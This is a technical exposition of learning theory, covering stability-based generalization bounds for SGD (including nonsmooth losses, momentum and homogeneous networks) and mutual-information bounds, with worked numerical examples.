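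$$\exp\Big(c\nu\sum_{k=t+1}^T\frac1k\Big)\le\Big(\frac Tt\Big)^{c\nu}.$$

The earliest differences grow the most. To control them, Hardt and colleagues use the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD first draws the differing example. The probability that it does so within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, and in that case the losses can differ by at most $M$. Otherwise, differences start to accumulate only after step $t_0$, when the steps are already small. Together these give

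$$\gamma\le\frac{Mt_0}n+\frac{2\Lambda^2}{\nu(n-1)}\Big(\frac T{t_0}\Big)^{c\nu}.$$

Set $q=c\nu$ and $M=1$. Choosing $t_0$ to balance the two terms gives

$$\gamma\le\frac{1+1/q}{n-1}\,(2c\Lambda^2)^{1/(q+1)}\,T^{q/(q+1)}.$$

The bound tends to zero as $n$ grows if $T$ grows more slowly than $n^{1+1/q}$, which allows more than one pass over the data. With $c=\nu=\Lambda=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and ten passes, the bound is 0.089. Raising $\nu$ to 10 increases it to 4.1, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

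Several common training techniques improve the constants. Weight decay at rate $\mu$, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, replaces $\nu$ with $\nu-\mu$ in the growth factor. Gradient clipping limits $\Lambda$ directly. Dropout, which sets random parts of the gradient to zero in this analysis, multiplies $\Lambda$ by a factor below 1.

Steps of order $1/t$ are rare in practice because they make training slow. With $c=\Lambda=1$, the parameters can move a total distance of at most about 12 in 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for a constant step of 0.01. *Stability of SGD* (2021) improved the bound for $1/t$ steps over a wide range of $T$, for example between $n$ and $n^{10}$, and proved a matching lower bound. For constant steps, the known technique still gave only an exponential upper bound. Some later analyses avoid the restriction to $1/t$ steps by adding noise to every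 step.

### Convex losses without smoothness

The hinge loss is convex but has a kink, where its gradient jumps. Suppose the loss is $|w|$ and the two runs are at $0.0005$ and $-0.0005$. With a step of 0.01, both cross the kink, to $-0.0095$ and $0.0095$. This shared step increases their distance from 0.001 to 0.019.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, bounded how fast such increases accumulate. For any convex loss, the difference between the gradients at two points never has a negative inner product with the difference between the points. When we expand the squared distance after a shared step, the cross term therefore cannot increase it, which leaves

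$$D_{t+1}^2\le D_t^2+4\Lambda^2\eta^2.$$

After $T$ shared steps the distance is at most $2\Lambda\eta\sqrt T$. The differing example, which SGD draws about $T/n$ times, adds a term of order $\Lambda\eta T/n$. Overall,

$$\gamma\le4\Lambda^2\Big(\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}n\Big).$$

The second term has the same order as the bound for smooth losses, but the first term does not shrink as $n$ grows if $\eta$ and $T$ are fixed. For one pass with $\eta=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 4.04, compared with 0.02 for a smooth loss.

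A better proof cannot remove the new term in general. Bassily and colleagues construct a training set in which every ordinary example has the loss $\max\{0,w_1-\tau,\dots,w_d-\tau\}$ for a tiny threshold $\tau$. This loss is flat at the starting point $w=0$, so a run with only ordinary examples never moves. The neighbouring set has one special example whose gradient pushes all coordinates slightly above $\tau$. After SGD draws it, each step on an ordinary example lowers a different one of the raised coordinates by $\eta$. After $j$ such steps the run has moved by $\eta$ in each of $j$ perpendicular directions, a distance of about $\eta\sqrt j$.

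This construction gives a lower bound of order $\min\{1,T/n\}\,\eta\sqrt T+\eta T/n$ on the expected distance between the runs, and for $T\ge n$ it matches the upper bound. For $T<n$, a refined upper bound has the same factor of $T/n$. The construction needs at least $\min\{T,1/\eta^2\}$ parameters, which is 10,000 in the example. It also relies on the exact starting point, and Bassily and colleagues leave open whether a random start would help.

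Smaller steps and longer training restore a useful guarantee. With $T=n^2$ and $\eta=R/(4\Lambda\sqrt{Tn})$, the stability and optimisation terms are both of order $1/\sqrt n$. For $R=\Lambda=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the expected excess risk is at most about 0.04, but training takes 10,000 passes over the data with steps of $2.5\times10^{-7}$. These bounds cannot give this rate with fewer than order $n^2$ steps, whatever the step sizes.

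A direct analysis without stability shows that a single pass with $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ has excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. However, *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that a second pass with the same step size can raise the loss on fresh data to a constant that does not shrink with $n$. From the second pass onwards, the worst-case loss is of order $1/(\eta T)+\eta\sqrt T$, so the $\eta\sqrt T$ term can appear in actual performance on new data as well as in a bound.

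Rounding can cause a similar problem even when the loss is smooth and convex. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) studies training with each parameter restricted to a grid with spacing $\Delta$. With a single parameter, rounding preserves the order of the two runs, and the stability bound is $(2\eta\Lambda+\Delta)\Lambda T/n$, close to the result without rounding. With more parameters, rounding can move the runs apart. If they differ by $(1,0)$ in grid units, a shared step can bring them to $(0,0)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$, which are closer together, but rounding sends the second to $(1,1)$, so the distance has risen from 1 to 1.41. The paper proves that SGD's stability can worsen in proportion to $T^2$ during the first pass.

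### Momentum

Most practical versions of SGD use momentum. Polyak's version keeps a running sum of gradients, $m_t=\theta m_{t-1}+\nabla\ell(W_t,Z_{i_t})$, and updates $W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta m_t$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Each gradient moves the parameters by $\eta$ times its length in the first step, $\theta\eta$ times its length in the next, then $\theta^2\eta$, and so on, for a total of $\eta/(1-\theta)$ times its length. Nesterov's version instead computes the gradient at a point further along the current direction.

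Hardt and colleagues suggested that momentum might speed up training but harm generalization, and later work gave some support to this. Attia and Koren constructed a smooth convex problem on which $\gamma$ grows exponentially with the number of steps when Nesterov's method uses the full training set at each step and momentum that rises towards 1. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues proved an upper bound for SGD with Polyak's momentum, but it required strong convexity and a $\theta$ far below the values practitioners use.

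Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, allow any constant $\theta$ in $[0,1)$ for non-negative, smooth, convex losses. They do not assume a fixed $\Lambda$. Instead they use the inequality $\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2\le2\nu\ell$, which holds for every non-negative $\nu$-smooth loss and makes gradients small wherever the loss is small. Their measure of stability is the squared distance between the models trained on $S$ and $S^{(i)}$, averaged over data, random indices and positions $i$. For Polyak's momentum with

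$$\eta\le\frac{(1-\theta)^2}{\nu(1+\theta)(3-\theta)},$$

this average is at most

$$\left(\frac{2(1+\theta)^2}{(1-\theta)^3}+\frac T{(1-\theta)^2n}\right)\frac{8e\nu\eta^2}n\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\,L_S(W_t).$$

Low training loss along the way therefore improves stability. If the average squared distance is $\varepsilon^2$, the expected generalization gap is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\nu\,\mathbb{E}L_S(W)}+\nu\varepsilon^2/2$.

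Lei and colleagues conclude that momentum increases the distance by at most a factor of order $(1-\theta)^{-3/2}$. For one pass with $\theta=0.9$ and the same training losses, their formula gives a distance 49 times that of plain SGD. Much of this increase arises because each gradient moves the parameters further in total. If we reduce $\eta$ so that $\eta/(1-\theta)$ equals the step size of plain SGD, the factor falls to 4.9.

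With suitable step sizes and at least order $n/(1-\theta)$ steps, both kinds of momentum reach an expected excess risk of order $\sqrt{L_*/n}$, where $L_*$ is the lowest expected loss in the class. If $L_*$ is below $1/n$, the rate improves to $1/n$. Plain SGD has the same rates, so constant momentum does not worsen the order of the guarantee. This does not contradict Attia and Koren's result, which concerns a deterministic algorithm and the worst pair of neighbouring training sets. But because the momentum result averages over training sets, it does not imply uniform stability or the high-probability bounds that follow from uniform stability.

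### Homogeneous neural networks

A network with output $\Phi(w;x)$ is $H$-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^H$. This holds for a network with $H$ layers, no constant offsets and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Deeper networks can also have a small $H$ if the earlier layers divide their weights by their norm. In two-class problems, the predicted label is the sign of the output, so it depends on the weights only through their direction $v=w/\lVert w\rVert$.

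Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, used this property to relax the $1/t$ requirement. They train with the loss $\max\{0,-y\Phi(w;x)\}$ and measure the generalization gap at $v$, on the unit sphere. The gradient at $w$ is $\lVert w\rVert^{H-1}$ times the gradient at $v$, and a movement of a given length changes the direction less when $w$ is long. A step of size $\eta_t$ therefore acts on the direction like a step of size

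$$\tilde\eta_t=\eta_t\lVert w_t\rVert^{H-2}.$$

This loss also shrinks the weights during training. If $\tilde\eta_t$ is of order $1/t$ with a large enough constant, the expected squared norm falls at least as fast as $1/t$. The actual step $\eta_t=\tilde\eta_t/\lVert w_t\rVert^{H-2}$ is then at least of order $t^{(H-4)/2}$ on average. For $H=3$ this lower bound is of order $1/\sqrt t$, which decays much more slowly than $1/t$.

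The stability proof is that of Hardt and colleagues, applied to the direction, with an extra factor for the projection back onto the sphere. For a loss on the sphere that is at most $M$, has bounded gradients and is $\nu$-smooth, the expected gap is at most of order

$$\frac{T^{m/(m+1)}}n,\qquad m=\frac{4c}{L_*}\Big(M+\frac\nu H\Big),$$

where $c\ge1$ depends on the step sizes and $L_*$ is now the lowest expected loss on the sphere. ReLU activations have kinks, so the theorem also allows the gradients to differ slightly from those of a smooth function, provided the error is small compared with $T/n$.

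The $1/t$ restriction still applies to the effective step $\tilde\eta_t$, so the result does not show that SGD is stable when the direction changes faster. The step size must also depend on the current norm of the weights (for $H=3$, it is proportional to $1/(t\lVert w_t\rVert)$), whereas practitioners usually fix a schedule in advance. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues on a three-layer ReLU network, this norm-dependent schedule reached about the same training accuracy as steps of order $1/\sqrt t$, and both did better than steps of order $1/t$.

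The theorem allows few passes over the data. $T$ must grow more slowly than $n^{1+1/m}$, where $m$ is at least 4 because $M$ is at least $L_*$. Ignoring constants, this limits training on 10,000 examples to at most ten passes. With $M=\nu=c=1$, $H=3$ and $L_*=0.1$, $m$ is 53 and the limit is about 1.2 passes.

The theorem also assumes that the labels are noisy, so that $L_*$ is above zero, and that the training loss never falls below $L_*/2$. The second assumption excludes networks that fit all their noisy labels. No bound on the generalization gap could be small for these networks, because their expected loss is at least $L_*$ and their training loss is below $L_*/2$, which makes the gap at least $L_*/2$.

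## Mutual-information stability and its basic bound

The $\gamma$ in uniform stability can depend on training sets that almost never occur. Mutual-information stability avoids this by averaging over the data distribution. It measures how much information the output $W$ contains about the training set $S$ when the examples come from $\mu$, so the same algorithm can be stable on one distribution and unstable on another.

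### Two definitions with the same name

Xu and Raginsky call an algorithm stable if

$$I(S;W)\le\varepsilon,$$

either for one distribution $\mu$ or for every $\mu$ at once. The version for every $\mu$ treats the algorithm as a noisy communication channel from data to hypothesis, and $\varepsilon$ limits the channel's capacity when its inputs are independent draws. This condition is input-output mutual-information stability.

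Other authors use the name for a condition on single examples. Suppose someone already knows every training example except $Z_i$. The conditional mutual information $I(W;Z_i\mid S^{\setminus i})$ is how much the output then tells them about $Z_i$, averaged over the examples they know. Per-example mutual-information stability requires

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i\mid S^{\setminus i})\le\varepsilon.$$

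Raginsky, Rakhlin and colleagues (2016), in *Information-theoretic analysis of stability and bias of learning algorithms*, studied stability of this kind for independent examples. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, required the inequality for every joint distribution of the $n$ examples, including those under which the examples are dependent. The difference matters when several algorithms reuse one dataset. To avoid confusion, the book chapter *Information-Theoretic Stability and Generalization* (2021) calls the per-example kind erasure mutual information.

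For independent examples, the two quantities satisfy

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i\mid S^{\setminus i})\;\le\;I(S;W)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i\mid S^{\setminus i}).$$

Both inequalities follow from the chain rule, under which the information in a pair equals the information in one part plus the information in the other given the first. Splitting $S$ into $S^{\setminus i}$ and $Z_i$ gives $I(S;W)=I(S^{\setminus i};W)+I(Z_i;W\mid S^{\setminus i})$. The last term is therefore at most $I(S;W)$ for every $i$, so the average of these terms is too.

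For the upper bound, reveal the examples in order. Write $Z_{<i}$ for the examples before $Z_i$ and $Z_{>i}$ for those after it. The chain rule gives

$$I(S;W)=\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i\mid Z_{<i}).$$

Each term can only grow if we add the later examples to the output:

$$I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{<i})\le I(W,Z_{>i};Z_i\mid Z_{<i})=I(Z_{>i};Z_i\mid Z_{<i})+I(W;Z_i\mid S^{\setminus i}).$$

The examples are independent, so the later ones carry no information about $Z_i$, and the first term on the right is zero. Summing over $i$ proves the bound, so per-example stability with parameter $\varepsilon$ implies $I(S;W)\le n\varepsilon$.

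Both ends of the range are possible. If the training set is 10,000 fair coin flips and the algorithm outputs only whether the number of heads is odd, anyone who knows 9,999 of the flips can work out the last one from the output. Every per-example term is therefore $\log2\approx0.69$ nats. The output has two equally likely values, so $I(S;W)$ is also 0.69 nats. An algorithm that outputs the whole training set has the same per-example terms, but its $I(S;W)$ is 6,931 nats.

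The upper bound can fail when the examples are not independent. If all the examples are copies of one fair coin flip, the others determine $Z_i$, so every per-example term is zero, but an algorithm that outputs the flip still reveals 0.69 nats about the data.

### From information to the generalization gap

Xu and Raginsky derive their bound from a general lemma about dependent variables. Let $X$ and $Y$ be any two random variables, and let $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ have the same individual distributions but be independent of each other. If $f(\bar X,\bar Y)$ is $\tau$-sub-Gaussian, then

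$$\big|\mathbb{E}f(X,Y)-\mathbb{E}f(\bar X,\bar Y)\big|\le\tau\sqrt{2I(X;Y)}.$$

The lemma limits how much dependence can change an average, which is why they call it a decoupling estimate.

The proof starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which gives a lower bound on KL divergence for any function $F$ with $\mathbb{E}_Qe^F$ finite:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ge\mathbb{E}_PF-\log\mathbb{E}_Qe^F.$$

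To see why it holds, let $Q_F$ be the distribution obtained by multiplying the probabilities under $Q$ by $e^F$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. Writing out the logarithms shows that the left side exceeds the right side by $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_F)$, which is never negative.

Now let $P$ be the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, let $Q$ be that of $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$, and set $F=\lambda f$ for a real number $\lambda$. The divergence is then $I(X;Y)$. The sub-Gaussian assumption gives $\log\mathbb{E}_Qe^{\lambda f}\le\lambda\,\mathbb{E}f(\bar X,\bar Y)+\lambda^2\tau^2/2$. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the two expectations of $f$, we get

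$$I(X;Y)\ge\lambda\Delta-\frac{\lambda^2\tau^2}2\qquad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

The right side is a parabola in $\lambda$ with its peak at $\lambda=\Delta/\tau^2$, where it equals $\Delta^2/(2\tau^2)$. Solving for $|\Delta|$ gives the lemma.

For learning, take $X=S$, $Y=W$ and $f(s,w)=L(w)-L_s(w)$. With the real training set, the expectation of $f$ is the expected generalization gap. With an independent training set, $S$ is fresh data for $W$ and the expectation is zero. If the loss of every fixed hypothesis is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, its average over $n$ independent examples is $\sigma/\sqrt n$-sub-Gaussian, so

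$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2I(S;W)}n}.$$

Xu and Raginsky apply the lemma to $L_S(W)$ without subtracting $L(W)$, which leaves a small gap in the proof. Suppose one hypothesis always has loss 0 and another always has loss 1. Both losses are constant, so $\sigma=0$, but $L_S(W)$ still varies with the choice of $W$. Subtracting $L(W)$ removes this variation and fixes the proof, so their theorem holds as stated.

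A loss between 0 and $M$ has $\sigma=M/2$, so the bound becomes $M\sqrt{I(S;W)/(2n)}$. It is informative only if the output contains less than 2 nats of information per training example. With 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 1 percentage point only if the output contains at most 2 nats (about 3 bits) of information about the entire training set.

### Earlier versions of the bound

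Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved the first version for a different problem. An analyst computes $m$ estimates $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ from a dataset and then chooses one of them, number $T$, to report. If each estimate is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$, the bias of the reported one satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\big|\le\sigma\sqrt{2I(T;\phi)}.$$

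The bound is close to exact when the analyst reports the largest of $m$ independent Gaussian estimates with mean zero. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so $I(T;\phi)=\log m$. For $m=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, the bound is 3.7 and the true bias, which is the expected maximum, is 3.2. The ratio of the bound to the bias tends to 1 as $m$ grows. Choosing at random among the top 100 estimates instead lowers the information to $\log 10$, the bound to 2.1, and the true bias to about 1.8.

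In a learning problem, the estimates are the training losses of the hypotheses. Russo and Zou assumed finitely many estimates, and Xu and Raginsky removed that restriction. The mutual information between $W$ and the list of training losses is at most $I(S;W)$, and it can be much less. For example, suppose each training example carries a random serial number that no hypothesis uses for prediction. An algorithm that stores these numbers in its output increases $I(S;W)$ but not the information about training losses. Xu and Raginsky still prefer $I(S;W)$ because it is usually much easier to calculate.

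The same inequality was already implicit in PAC-Bayes theory, which compares the distribution of the algorithm's output with a prior $Q$ fixed before seeing the data. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, trace the information-theoretic approach to work by Tong Zhang in 2006, and Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, recover the bound above from an inequality in that work. The two theories are connected by the identity

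$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W|S}\,\|\,Q\big)=I(S;W)+\mathrm{KL}\big(P_W\,\|\,Q\big).$$

The distribution $P_W$ of the output over all possible training sets is usually impossible to compute. Since the last term is never negative, any convenient $Q$ gives an upper bound on $I(S;W)$ without it. (Minimising training loss plus $1/\beta$ times this upper bound leads to the Gibbs algorithm.)

### Choosing among k hypotheses

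If an algorithm has only $k$ possible outputs, then $I(S;W)\le H(W)\le\log k$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{2n}}.$$

With $k=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, the information bound is $\sqrt{6.9/20{,}000}\approx0.019$. Uniform convergence gives a bound of 0.023 for the same class, which holds with 95% probability, so the information bound is little improvement if we know only how many outputs the algorithm can produce.

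The improvement is larger when the algorithm usually returns the same hypothesis. Suppose that under $\mu$ the algorithm returns one hypothesis on 99% of training sets, and the other 999 share the remaining 1% equally. The entropy of the output is then 0.125 nats, and the bound falls to 0.0025. If the algorithm minimises training loss, 0.0025 also bounds its expected excess risk. However, an analyst who does not know $\mu$ cannot calculate the entropy and has to use $\log k$ instead.

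Rounding extends the argument to hypotheses with continuous parameters. Xu and Raginsky consider $d$ parameters forming a vector of length at most $B$, and round the output to the nearest point of a finite grid, moving it by at most $1/\sqrt n$. The grid needs at most $(2B\sqrt{dn})^d$ points, so the expected gap of the rounded output is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2d}n\log\big(2B\sqrt{dn}\big)}.$$

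For $d=10$, $B=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.057. With as many parameters as examples, it is 2.2, which gives no information because the gap cannot exceed 1.

### The cost of high probability

The bound so far concerns the average gap over many training sets. To get a statement about a single run, Feldman and Steinke ask how much dependence can raise the probability of a bad event. Suppose the event would have probability $q$ if $W$ were independent of $S$, and has probability $p$ in reality. Recording only whether the event happened cannot increase the divergence between the two situations, so the divergence between a coin with bias $p$ and a coin with bias $q$ is at most $I(S;W)$. That divergence is at least $p\log(1/q)-\log2$, and therefore

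$$p\le\frac{I(S;W)+\log2}{\log(1/q)}.$$

The guarantee is weak because it depends only on the logarithm of $q$. If the output reveals one bit of information about the data, an event with a one-in-a-million probability on fresh data could have a probability of up to 10% on the training data.

Let the bad event be a gap larger than $\alpha$. Hoeffding's inequality gives $q\le2\exp(-2n\alpha^2/M^2)$. Solving for $\alpha$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

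$$\big|L(W)-L_S(W)\big|\le M\sqrt{\frac1{2n}\left(\frac{I(S;W)+\log2}\delta+\log2\right)}.$$

The bound divides the information by $\delta$, so the margin grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks, as it does for hypothesis stability. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.087 at $\delta=0.05$ and 0.87 at $\delta=0.0005$. Uniform convergence gives margins of 0.023 and 0.028 at the same values of $\delta$.

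Xu and Raginsky reached the same dependence on $\delta$ by another route. Like Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 proof, theirs considers many independent datasets and selects a run with a large gap. If a gap above $\alpha$ had probability greater than $\delta$ in each of about $1/\delta$ runs, the largest absolute gap would exceed $\alpha/2$ on average. But all the runs together reveal at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ nats, and the selection adds at most $\log(2/\delta)$. The decoupling lemma then limits the expected gap, which leads to a contradiction if

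$$n\ge\frac{8\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac\varepsilon\delta+\log\frac2\delta\right).$$

For the 1,000 hypotheses at $\delta=0.05$, the margin from this formula is 0.17, about twice the one above. The term $\varepsilon/\delta$ adds little to the margin when $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta\log(2/\delta)$, which is only 0.18 nats at $\delta=0.05$.

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2018) prove in *Learners that Use Little Information* that the factor $1/\delta$ is necessary. They construct a learner whose output reveals a bounded number of bits about the training set, however large the set is, but whose generalization gap is at least 1/2 with probability at least $1/n$. These failures are too frequent for a margin that depends on $\delta$ only through $\log(1/\delta)$, as in Kearns and Ron's leave-one-out example.

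A simple algorithm shows how this can happen. Labels are fair coin flips, and the algorithm has a fixed list of $4^n$ randomly generated labelling rules. With probability $1-1/n$ it ignores the data and returns the first rule. Otherwise it searches the list for a rule that labels all $n$ examples correctly, and almost always finds one, which has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1/2. The result of a search carries at most $n\log4$ nats of information about the data, but the algorithm searches with probability only $1/n$, so $I(S;W)$ is at most $\log4\approx1.4$ nats. For $n=10{,}000$, the formula above bounds the probability of a gap of 1/2 by 0.0004, about four times the true value.

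Any bound that uses only $I(S;W)$ must therefore include this factor. A particular algorithm can still do much better, as the finite class shows. Mutual information is an average, so it can be the same for an algorithm that always reveals a little about the training data and one that occasionally reveals all of it.

### Reusing one dataset

People often use the same data several times, for example to choose a type of model, then its settings, then its parameters. Let $W_1,\dots,W_k$ be the outputs of successive algorithms, each of which sees $S$ and all the earlier outputs. By the chain rule,

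$$I(S;W_k)\le I(S;W_1,\dots,W_k)=\sum_{j=1}^kI(S;W_j\mid W_1,\dots,W_{j-1}).$$

Xu and Raginsky use this to bound the generalization gap of the final output. Choosing one of 100 model types and then one of 1,000 parameter settings reveals at most $\log 100+\log 1{,}000\approx 11.5$ nats about the training data. With 10,000 examples, the expected gap is at most 0.024, even if the second choice depends on the first.

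The counting argument works here because the information is at most $\log k$ under every distribution of the data. Other bounds on $I(S;W)$ may assume that the examples are independent, and conditioning on the earlier outputs can make them dependent. For example, if we know from an earlier output that two coin flips match, each flip determines the other.

Feldman and Steinke illustrate the difficulty with an algorithm that reports the average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the numbers are independent and $n$ is large, the report reveals almost nothing about them, because the average barely varies. But if all the numbers are equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average varies by a full unit and the report reveals about 0.11 nats, no matter how large $n$ is. Adding up this worst case over many reports would give a useless total.

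Their per-example definition solves the problem. If one algorithm is stable with parameter $\varepsilon$, and a second is stable with parameter $\varepsilon'$ for every possible output of the first, running both is stable with parameter $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$. The proof splits the information about each $Z_i$ into what the first output reveals and what the second adds once the first is known. Fixing the first output changes the distribution of the training set and may make the examples dependent. The definition covers dependent examples too, so the second algorithm still adds at most $\varepsilon'$ on average. This step would fail if stability were required only for independent examples. Because the original examples are independent draws from $\mu$, the total information about the training set is at most $n(\varepsilon+\varepsilon')$.

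### Answering queries with noise

Feldman and Steinke apply this to a system that answers questions about a population from a sample. A statistical query is a function $\psi$ with values between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants its mean over $\mu$, such as the error rate of a classifier. The analyst asks $k$ queries and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers.

If the queries are fixed in advance, the sample averages are all accurate to within order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Adaptive queries can produce much larger errors. An analyst could ask how often each of many useless features agrees with the label, then combine the features into one classifier, reversing those that agree less than half the time. The small accidental correlations add up, so when the last query asks for the classifier's accuracy, the sample average can be wrong by order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

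Adding noise to each answer limits this effect. For query $\psi_j$, let $m_j$ be its average on the sample and $s_j^2$ its variance there. The system answers

$$v_j=m_j+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }\max\{s_j^2/t,\;1/T\},$$

where $t$ and $T$ set the noise level. To measure stability, compare the distribution of the answer with its distribution when one example is removed. Removing example $i$ moves the average by $(\psi_j(Z_i)-m_j)/(n-1)$. Two Gaussians with the same variance $v$ and means $a$ apart have KL divergence $a^2/(2v)$. Averaged over $i$, the squared movement is $s_j^2/(n-1)^2$, so with noise of variance $s_j^2/t$ the average divergence is about

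$$\frac{s_j^2}{n^2}\cdot\frac t{2s_j^2}=\frac t{2n^2}.$$

The variance of the query cancels. Removing an example also changes the variance of the noise slightly, and Feldman and Steinke show that the total is still at most $t/n^2$. They also prove that this average divergence bounds the per-example mutual information.

By composition, $k$ answers are stable with parameter $kt/n^2$, so together they reveal at most $kt/n$ nats about the sample. Setting $t=n\sqrt{2\log(2k)/k}$ makes this bound $\sqrt{2k\log(2k)}$, which does not depend on the sample size. For 1,000 queries, the bound is about 123 nats.

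Exact answers reveal more than noisy ones. The sample average for a yes-or-no query has $n+1$ possible values, so $k$ exact answers can reveal up to $k\log(n+1)$ nats about the data, or about 13,800 for 1,000 queries on a million examples. The basic bound on the expected gap of a query chosen after seeing all the answers is then 0.083 for exact answers and 0.008 for noisy ones.

The noise also adds error of its own, so the useful measure is the distance from each answer to the true mean. With $T=n^2/k$, Feldman and Steinke prove that the largest error among the $k$ answers, measured in units of

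$$\max\{\tau\,\mathrm{sd}_j,\;\tau^2\},\qquad\tau=\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{2k\log(2k)}}n},$$

is at most 4 in expectation. Here $\mathrm{sd}_j$ is the standard deviation of query $j$ in the population. In the example, four units are about 0.022 for a property that half the population has, and 0.004 for a property that 1% has. Earlier methods based on differential privacy added the same noise to both queries, because that definition must protect against replacing an example with any possible value.

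### Infinite information from deterministic algorithms

A deterministic algorithm with discrete output has $I(S;W)=H(W)$, since the training set determines the output. If the output is continuous, the information can be infinite. Suppose the examples are drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, the algorithm returns their average $w$, and the loss is $(w-z)^2$. Only one value of $w$ is possible for a given training set, and that value has probability zero under the marginal distribution of $W$. The KL divergence that defines $I(S;W)$ is therefore infinite.

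The sample average is nevertheless very stable. Swapping one example changes it by at most $1/n$ and the loss by at most $2/n$, so $\gamma\le2/n$. The expected gap is $1/(6n)$, or 0.000017 for 10,000 examples. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, point out that KL divergence depends only on ratios of probabilities and ignores distances between hypotheses. Two averages that differ in the tenth decimal place therefore count as completely different outputs, even though their losses are practically the same.

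Rounding the average makes the information finite, but the bound is still loose. Rounded to four decimal places, the average carries about 4.8 nats, and the bound on the gap is 0.015. Each further decimal place adds 2.3 nats, so at sixteen places the bound is 0.040, although the gap has hardly changed.

The random order in which SGD draws its examples need not make the mutual information finite. For a given training set and number of steps, there are only finitely many orders, so the output can take only finitely many values. If each of those values has probability zero when the training set is unknown, the mutual information is infinite. Continuous noise can prevent this. If we add Gaussian noise to the average in the example, with the same variance as the average itself, the mutual information between the output and the training set is at most $\frac12\log2\approx0.35$ nats.

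### Learning a threshold

The information in the last example was infinite because of needless precision, which rounding can remove. For some problems, however, the information that every learner of a natural kind must reveal grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

Let the inputs be whole numbers from 1 to $N$. A threshold $t$ labels every input of at least $t$ as 1 and the rest as 0. The class of thresholds has VC dimension 1, so uniform convergence guarantees a small gap for any learner, whatever $N$ is. Consider a learner that always outputs a threshold that labels its training examples correctly. If it sees $i$ with label 0 and a larger number $j$ with label 1, it must return a threshold above $i$ and no higher than $j$.

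Suppose the learner is deterministic, ignores the order of its examples and trains on two of them. If $N=2^r$, some input $a$ has $r$ partners that each give a different threshold when paired with $a$. The proof is by induction on $r$, splitting the inputs into a lower and an upper half. By the induction hypothesis, the lower half contains an input $a$ with $r-1$ partners whose different thresholds all lie in that half, and the upper half contains a similar input $b$. The threshold from pairing $a$ with $b$ is new for $a$ if it lies in the upper half and new for $b$ if it lies in the lower half, so one of them has $r$ partners with different thresholds.

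At least half of the partners lie on the same side of $a$, so a single correct threshold can separate them all from $a$. Let the data distribution put probability $1/2$ on $a$ and spread the rest equally over $r/2$ of these partners. A training set of two examples then contains $a$ and one partner half the time, and the output reveals which partner it was. Hence $I(S;W)\ge\frac12\log(r/2)$, which grows without limit as $N$ grows.

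Bassily, Moran and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\log\log N/n^2$ for $n$ examples. Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018) give the argument for randomised learners in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*. Their version replaces different thresholds with output distributions that each put at least half their probability on their own set, where these sets are disjoint.

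The bound grows extremely slowly. For the $2^{64}$ inputs that a 64-bit number can represent, the two-example bound is only 1.7 nats, and $\log\log N/n^2$ is negligible for any ordinary training set. The result matters mainly for theory, because it means that no finite limit on $I(S;W)$ can hold for learners of this kind on every domain and every distribution, even for one of the simplest classes to which uniform convergence applies.

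The lower bound also depends on what the learner knows. Bassily, Moran and colleagues show that order $d\log n$ bits are enough for a class of VC dimension $d$, independently of $N$, if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019), in *Average-Case Information Complexity of Learning*, prove that some learner restricted to hypotheses in the class reveals only order $d$ bits for most choices of the correct hypothesis, so the difficult thresholds are exceptions.

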